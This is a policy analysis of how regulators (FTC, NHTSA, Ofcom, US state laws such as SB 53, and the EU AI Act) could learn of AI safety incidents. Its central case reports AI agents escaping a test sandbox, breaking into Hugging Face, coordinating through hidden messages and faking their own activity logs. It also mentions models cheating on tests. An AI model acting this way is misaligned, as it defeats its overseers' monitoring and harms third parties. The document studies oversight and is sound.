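The FTC's 2026 inquiry is an investigation that uses civil investigative demands under section 20 of the FTC Act (*Civil investigative demands* in the U.S. Code). The press usually calls these subpoenas, but according to the FTC's memo, its consumer-protection staff may use only civil investigative demands when they suspect unfair or deceptive practices. A demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony, whereas a section 6(b) order can require written answers and supporting documents but not testimony. A company can challenge either with the same kind of petition.

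The FTC launched the inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It became public on September 30. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covered METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had both used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. On October 14 the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. The demands covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi's source also expected demands to go to third parties later.

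On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demand and said that people at other AI companies had received similar ones (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic filed to go public the same day and warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of November 4, the FTC had not announced any formal action or a date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

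These demands can require a laboratory to disclose much more internal information than the earlier studies did. Several of the incidents involved unreleased models, so documents about the incidents may include test logs, internal messages and accounts of what engineers knew. Executives will also have to answer follow-up questions in person, so a carefully worded summary will be less useful to the company.

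The FTC must still connect the evidence to consumers. Its memo defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The case would be fairly simple if a company advertised safeguards it knew were failing, and Merken and Scarcella give the concealment of known security weaknesses as an example. But an unreleased model has no customers, so a developer could argue that a dangerous result in a sealed test had not misled or injured anyone.

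The inquiry also came late, with the first demands going out about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The FTC knew where to look because companies and outside researchers had already disclosed the incidents. In September, before the FTC had sent its demands for documents, Ferguson told Reuters that reviews of logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae.

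Other developers may learn little while the case lasts. The FTC's memo describes investigations before a complaint as generally non-public, and the companies' lawyers have good reason to guard every answer because the agency could use it in court. Commissioner Meador distinguished the chatbot study, which would build understanding, from targeted law enforcement inquiries, which might follow if warranted. But the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) describes a usual sequence from orders to reports to investigations and lawsuits, so companies may answer even a study as if they expected litigation.

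### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, used existing law to create a reporting duty. Its Standing General Order relies on 49 U.S.C. 30166, which lets the agency require reports or answers from any person "by general or special order". The order named more than 100 manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

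A crash counts if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Under the 2021 order, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. A crash was serious if it involved a death, a hospital-treated injury, an air-bag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies reported other crashes of fully automated systems once a month.

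NHTSA relaxed these rules in an amendment that took effect in June 2025. The amendment gave companies five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, or a minor crash of a fully automated system if property damage was below $1,000. The change reduced companies' paperwork but made level 2 figures from before and after it hard to compare.

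NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten and a half months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving level 2 systems, 273 of them from Tesla, and 130 involving fully automated systems. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank companies because they were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. Tesla could also learn of crashes from data that its cars transmitted, while some rivals relied on customers' complaints. A company that monitors its products poorly will know of fewer crashes to report, and an AI developer that kept few logs of what its agents did would likewise know of fewer incidents.

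The order applies even to software that customers cannot buy. If a company is testing an unfinished driving system and the car hits a cyclist on a city street, it must report the crash, but it need not report hitting a dummy on a private track. An AI laboratory's sealed test environment resembles the track, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped theirs and reached the public internet. A comparable AI rule could start the reporting deadline at that point, whether or not the model was on sale.

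On October 2, 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash on time, but neither its first report nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging, which the robotaxi's video showed.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and to accept closer supervision for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The civil penalty was far below the statutory maximum, which exceeded $100 million for a related series of violations. Losing its California driverless permits, which the state suspended three weeks after the crash, probably hurt Cruise more.

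The case is good evidence that a deadline does not ensure a complete answer. It also shows why regulators need a way to check reports. NHTSA could compare Cruise's account with video of the street. If an AI developer left the worst part of an incident out of its report, the evidence might exist only in the developer's own logs.

### The EU's unadopted information tool

The Single Market Information Tool, which the European Commission proposed in May 2017, would have let the Commission question companies directly about how the EU's internal market was working. It is easily confused with Regulation 2018/1724, which was proposed in the same package. That regulation created the single digital gateway, a web portal that helps people and businesses find rules and complete official procedures in other member states. The regulation provides for collecting feedback from the portal's users but does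 not let the Commission demand answers from companies.

The proposed tool never became law. The Commission could have used it only when a serious difficulty in applying EU law threatened an important policy objective, and only after other sources of information had proved inadequate. It would have had to adopt a formal decision before sending requests. The proposal exempted the smallest firms and set fines of up to 1% of annual turnover for companies that gave false or misleading answers.

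Even if legislators had adopted the tool, it would have worked slowly for AI safety, because officials would have had to show that a serious problem existed before asking about it. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission now relies on the AI Act's power to request information.

### Ofcom's information notices

Section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require any information it needs to carry out its online safety functions or to decide whether to do so, so it can ask for information before it suspects a breach. Ofcom can send a notice to the provider of a regulated service or to someone else who appears to have the information. The notice must state what Ofcom wants, why and by when, and the demand must be proportionate.

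Section 100 also lets Ofcom go beyond documents and require a company to allow remote, real-time viewing of how a system or algorithm works, or to run a specified test while officials watch. Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager responsible for the response, who can face prosecution if the company fails to comply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

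The fines Ofcom has imposed for failing to answer information requests have been much smaller. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for ignoring its requests. A month later it fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI service for making nude images of people from ordinary photographs, £50,000 for lacking age checks and another £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. Fines of this size might not persuade a large AI developer to comply, though the Act allows far larger ones.

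Ofcom can act quickly when it knows what to ask. In January 2026, after users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, Ofcom contacted X on a Monday and gave it until that Friday to explain. It opened a formal investigation the following week. But by then the images were already circulating, and officials knew from press reports what to look for.

Ofcom's powers depend on which services the Online Safety Act regulates. In November 2024 it explained that the Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search several websites. A chatbot that did neither could fall outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. If a platform planned to add a new model to a regulated service, Ofcom could ask for the risk assessment or require a demonstration before launch. It would have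 much weaker grounds for asking about a model that a laboratory used only for its own research.

### What each power could reveal about an unreleased model

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment and copied files from another company's server. The developer has told nobody outside its own organization.

| Power | What officials need first | What they could learn | What they would probably miss |
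|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | A vote to study a subject that covers the model | Sworn written answers and supporting documents on training, tests and safeguards | Events outside the study's subject or after the company complies |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Logs, internal messages and testimony | Dangers with no plausible link to consumers |
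| NHTSA crash order | A road crash with a driving system engaged | A prompt report on the crash, even for test software | Everything else, including this incident |
| EU tool as proposed in 2017 | A serious difficulty in applying EU law | Company data relevant to that difficulty | This incident, unless it raised such a difficulty |
| Ofcom information notice | A link to its online safety functions | Documents, answers and a live test | Models with no connection to a regulated service |

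The FTC could obtain the most information, but only if it knew about the incident or was already studying a relevant subject. Even if it served a section 6(b) order on April 1, the developer would have until April 15 to contact the staff and until May 16, 74 days after the escape, to answer. A reporting duty with the crash order's five-day deadline would require notice by March 8.

An early notice may contain much less than the answers to an order like the FTC's on chatbots, but a regulator can use it to decide what to demand next. NHTSA can do this because it receives crash reports and can also investigate and order recalls.

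The FTC might be able to create a similar reporting requirement under its existing law. Section 6(b) also authorizes "general or special orders", nearly the same words NHTSA relies on, and it expressly permits annual reports. The FTC could try ordering large AI developers to file a special report after each defined incident. It would need paperwork approval if the order covered ten or more companies, and the developers might object that Congress gave the FTC this power to study business conduct, whereas NHTSA's power serves a vehicle safety statute. The order would also have to define an incident clearly enough that a developer could not treat an escape from a test as an ordinary experimental result.

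## Incident reports and periodic risk summaries under US state laws

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to notify the state of a "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same way. Developers with large revenues must also send regular summaries of the risks that arise when they use their models internally.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is the oldest of the state laws and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026. It adopted some of California's key definitions but kept a shorter deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, according to Digital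 Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's duties were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Which developers must report

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. In all three states, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer can be covered even if no single stage exceeds the threshold. BIS's 2024 proposal left open whether to count those later stages. In California and New York, the developer must itself have used that much computing, or intend to, so a start-up that lightly adapts another company's model is not covered.

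Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must send the periodic summaries. An investor-funded startup that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $40 million in revenue would have to report an incident but not send summaries. It would also have less reason to comply, because the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

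New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and a contact for officials' inquiries.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under all three laws, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

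- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

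A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

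These definitions leave out some serious events. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and sold them abroad, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to a death, an injury, or harm on the scale described above. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed a company's records at a cost of $200 million, the first three categories would not require a report. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, an event that could have caused the harm a law covers but did not.

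Legislators narrowed California's SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, three others opposed it unless legislators amended it further, and Anthropic supported it.

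SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage. However, that definition only determines which employees the provisions protect. An engineer responsible for preventing such thefts would be protected as a whistleblower, but the company would not have to report them.

### From the developer to the state

The three laws differ mainly in who receives the reports and when they are due.

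| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
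| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule with the agency's agreement |
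| State's first public-sector summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

California developers file through a secure portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can also report incidents there, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

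An incident report can be very short. The California form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could write that on March 3 an agent running on an unreleased model disabled part of its own monitoring during internal use and hid this from staff, and that the model is capable of serious cyberattacks. The company would not have to say how long the monitoring was off, how staff noticed, or whether the same thing had happened before. It may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to. NHTSA's federal crash order, by contrast, originally required an update on the tenth day.

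The two states also start the deadline at different points, which could matter more than the difference in length. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Suppose engineers find altered logs on a Monday and by Wednesday have good evidence that an agent altered them to avoid detection. If the facts also supported a reasonable belief that catastrophic risk had increased, the developer would owe New York a report by Saturday, even if its engineers needed another month to be certain. In California, it could argue that the 15 days began only once they were certain.

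A developer that must give the 24-hour warning can choose the authority that suits the incident, such as a police force. Officials at the state office may therefore hear about the most urgent cases from someone other than the developer.

SB 53 has no procedure for Cal OES to ask follow-up questions, but New York's office can adopt regulations requiring additional information, including information after an incident. Such regulations could address reports that lack detail without new legislation. The office might also try to require notices of lesser events, though a developer could object that the legislature had already defined which events must be reported.

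All three laws let companies report under a federal standard instead if the state has formally accepted that standard as at least as strict. New York would still get a copy of any such report when the company sent it to the federal authorities. California's law has no similar requirement, so its office could end up with less information than it has now. There was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents in the autumn of 2026, so the difference was still theoretical.

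### Summaries of risk from internal use

The periodic summaries cover only the internal-use assessments that a large developer has made, so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise. The laws also set no minimum for what an assessment must examine. However, large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. In practice, how much information the summaries contain depends on what each company has promised in its framework.

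Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive when a company must report what its assessments find but no rule sets how thorough they must be, because the company then has a reason to assess less. The better argument for periodic reports, which they attribute to METR, is that these reports take less time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

None of the laws defines "internal use". A model that writes code for a developer's engineers is clearly in use, but the developer might argue that a model undergoing a hacking test is still in development. The definition of catastrophic risk somewhat supports this argument because it lists "development" and "use" separately. On that reading, the summaries could omit the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

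The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. Under the final law, they instead send summaries to Cal OES in confidence.

### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, for the hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

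In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their investigation, with new details. Pho (2026) summarised the findings in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

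Three of the four categories are easy to rule out because the breach caused no physical injury and cost far less than $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested it against the deception category, which requires an incident to meet several conditions at once.

**Deception against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may just have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that METR later reported make this condition much easier to satisfy, since logs are one of the main ways developers monitor agents.

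**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena read this exclusion as applying only when an evaluation is meant to bring out deception that subverts the developer's controls. Their reading fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task. If OpenAI had designed the test to see whether its agents would try to escape, the exclusion would probably have applied. The exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report their successful safety tests.

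**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking ability raises the possible harm from a model, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury or a $1 billion loss. The opposing argument is that the agents also escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without human direction, two kinds of conduct included in the definition of catastrophic risk. That makes the breach better evidence of danger than a high test score, but it does not show that a far larger attack has become materially more likely.

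Arnold and Llerena assume that the models were large enough to count as frontier models, which could also be disputed. The estimate for GPT-5 was below the state threshold, and the figures for the models involved in the breach would need checking.

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A court could disagree, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. But OpenAI had a reasonable case, on the evidence available in July, that it owed the state no report.

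### Judging an incident before anyone has investigated it

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that only an investigation could show whether an event meets the definition. Deciding whether an agent deceived its developer requires knowing what instructions it had, what it did to its logs and whether it was trying to avoid detection. Deciding whether catastrophic risk has increased requires knowing how secure the test environment was and how difficult it was to regain control. Officials need incident reports to learn these facts, but a company doesn't have to send a report until the facts are established.

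The dates of the Hugging Face case show the problem. Snow told legislators that the breach fell below the threshold. About two weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published evidence that the agents had faked logs. OpenAI gave them access to only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the problem. They could not establish what OpenAI had known in May.

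In the first days after an incident, only the developer can judge whether it meets the reporting definition, and the developer has an interest in concluding that it doesn't. If the developer decides the incident doesn't qualify, it files no report, and officials have no decision to review. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it, according to Mission Local.

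NHTSA's crash order avoids much of this difficulty because simple facts determine whether a crash must be reported. A car company can quickly find out where a crash happened and whether the system was engaged, and it must report before anyone knows why the car crashed.

If SB 53 had covered the breach, the report might have added little to what was already public. OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test by July 21, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than August 5, two weeks after the company had told the public. New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by July 24 at the latest. A notice about the irregular activity in May would have been far more useful to officials, but OpenAI might have been even less likely to recognise that activity as a critical safety incident.

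Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could change the government's understanding of risk. Companies would report unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would trigger a report, but a company could no longer stay silent merely because neither was proven. "Unexpected" is also vague, and companies could argue over it. But staff can usually say on the day whether they expected an event, while deciding whether it increased the risk of a catastrophe could take them months.

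### The case for a narrow definition

A wide definition of an incident could produce more reports than officials can use. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted as an incident, a large developer might have to report thousands, and officials could easily miss a serious incident among them. A Cal OES spokesperson made a similar point, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

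Another reason for caution is that a company that could face a large penalty for failing to report needs to know when the duty applies. The three categories based on harm are reasonably clear, because deaths and injuries are usually easy to confirm. But the deception category is narrow and still unclear. A developer's lawyers could spend weeks debating each of its conditions, and in a case like Hugging Face they could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

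Writing the report is a small burden when the law requires only a date and a few sentences. The greater burden is the time engineers would spend establishing the facts while still trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at first and a full report once it had resolved the problem. For less serious events, they would allow periodic reports that combine and anonymise cases, which would also reduce the number of reports officials had to read.

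A definition could therefore be wider without causing a flood of reports, if the first notice was brief and companies reported minor cases in batches. The legislature would still have to decide which cases need immediate notice. It could require immediate notice only when a model gets out of its test environment or reaches another organisation's systems, which a company can usually confirm without judging the model's motives.

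### Proposals to amend SB 53

On August 3 the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI was the first leading developer to seek changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around internal controls.

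This wording is clearer than the deception category and does not depend on the model's intentions. It also uses "could", so it may cover near misses. It would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, but not a model that reached the internet without compromising anyone's confidential information. KQED describes a possible example, in which another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. More importantly, the sentence that Engadget quotes would require monitoring. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect such conduct and have no duty to report it.

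The request was only partly the reversal that press accounts described. OpenAI had opposed Senator Scott Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its position on Wiener's SB 53 was less clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not name the bill. The Next Web says OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for the law, found OpenAI's account of its support "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release.

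Neither Wiener nor Newsom's office responded to Politico's questions about the request. In late July, Wiener had told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, a claim that is hard to test because that bill never took effect. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, was more critical of SB 53, saying at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it.

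Wiener then joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in proposing that developers negotiate a common framework for the pace of AI development and let third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said that this should not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. Their proposal did not address the definition of a critical safety incident.

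The Next Web reported on August 24 that California's legislative session was in its final days and that OpenAI's changes might not pass in time. On September 9, Mission Local still described SB 53 with its original reporting limits and mentioned no amendment. A spokesperson for Newsom told the site that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It does not require the department to reconsider what counts as an incident.

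Cal OES does not have to produce its first summary of incident reports until 2027, so the public had no official count in the autumn of 2026. The office will send the summary to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and combined. It will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The summary will not include the Hugging Face breach unless Cal OES changes its view of the threshold for such incidents.

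## Post-market monitoring and serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI told the European Commission about it before the public knew. The EU's AI Act has two separate requirements to report serious incidents. Companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report since August 2025. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients, will not have to until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed their obligations in July 2026. The Act calls the responsible company in both cases the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and places it on the EU market.

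### Monitoring a high-risk system in use

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas of use, including employment and law enforcement, and specifically names emergency patient triage. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs once it is on sale or in use. This post-market monitoring must continue for the system's whole lifetime, and the provider must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces that use the system do not have to share sensitive operational data.

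For a triage system, useful data would include how often nurses overrule a ranking, what happened to patients ranked as non-urgent, and whether errors became more common after a software update. Hospitals hold most of this data. The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system (deployers) to monitor it, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep its logs for at least six months. But a provider that receives only the logs will see how patients were ranked and not what happened to them.

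Article 72 requires the provider to set out its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation it prepares before sale. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but they don't receive the plan automatically. Monitoring still matters for incident reporting, because a company that doesn't look for failures will have few to report. The US crash figures for automated vehicles also depended on how well companies detected crashes.

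### The definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

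The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, since a single death is enough. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance on September 26, 2025 (Loring, 2025, *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued on Serious Incident Reporting*), along with a draft reporting template, and took comments until November 7.

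Fundamental rights were the hardest part to define, because almost any unfair decision by an AI system might infringe someone's rights. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft limits reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. If recruitment software rejected a single applicant because of her name, she might have a discrimination claim, but the provider probably wouldn't have to report it.

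Under the draft, "indirectly" has a broad meaning. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the incident is still in scope. Incident reporting could hardly work otherwise, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and a person will often make the final decision.

The definition still requires harm, so it leaves out near misses. If a triage system ranks heart-attack patients as non-urgent for a month but nurses catch every error, no serious incident has occurred. Article 20 partly fills this gap by requiring a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate immediately and inform the authorities. But it sets no fixed deadline, and the provider can argue that the nurses kept the risk under control.

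### Deadlines, investigation and response under Article 73

*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

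The provider must also report within an outer limit, normally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. All these limits run from when the provider becomes aware, so it can't gain time by continuing to study the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

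The Act's wording makes it unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The time limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that is slow to tell the software company could use up some of the company's time to report. Deployers that identify a serious incident must tell the provider immediately and also inform the authorities.

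After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters more for AI than for most products because a company can replace a faulty model for every customer overnight, leaving investigators unable to test the original.

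The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. A provider that fails to report faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Many providers already report accidents under other EU laws. If the provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under one of those laws, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. These exceptions spare companies from reporting the same death twice, but they mean that no single authority will receive every report about AI.

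### What the Omnibus postponed

Providers of high-risk systems were due to start complying on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated July 8 and in force from July 27, postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice their obligations are delayed until those dates too.

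The European Commission justified the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards and other support. To give businesses more flexibility, it also proposed dropping the harmonised monitoring plan that the original Act required it to prescribe. Providers would still need a plan, but an authority comparing several triage products might find that each company had measured something different.

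Under the Commission's guidance on the original Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are also exempt until someone significantly modifies them. If that principle carries over to the new dates, a hospital that installs a triage system in 2027 could run it for years before its provider had to file any incident report under the Act. For some systems, the postponement would then last longer than the official 16 months.

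The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It now also enforces the Act for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on the models themselves.

### Reports on models with systemic risk

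Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers must send this information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta has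 the same statutory duty as the others, but it can argue about how many days "undue delay" allows.

| Event | High-risk system, Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
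| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a reportable infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| After the first report | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

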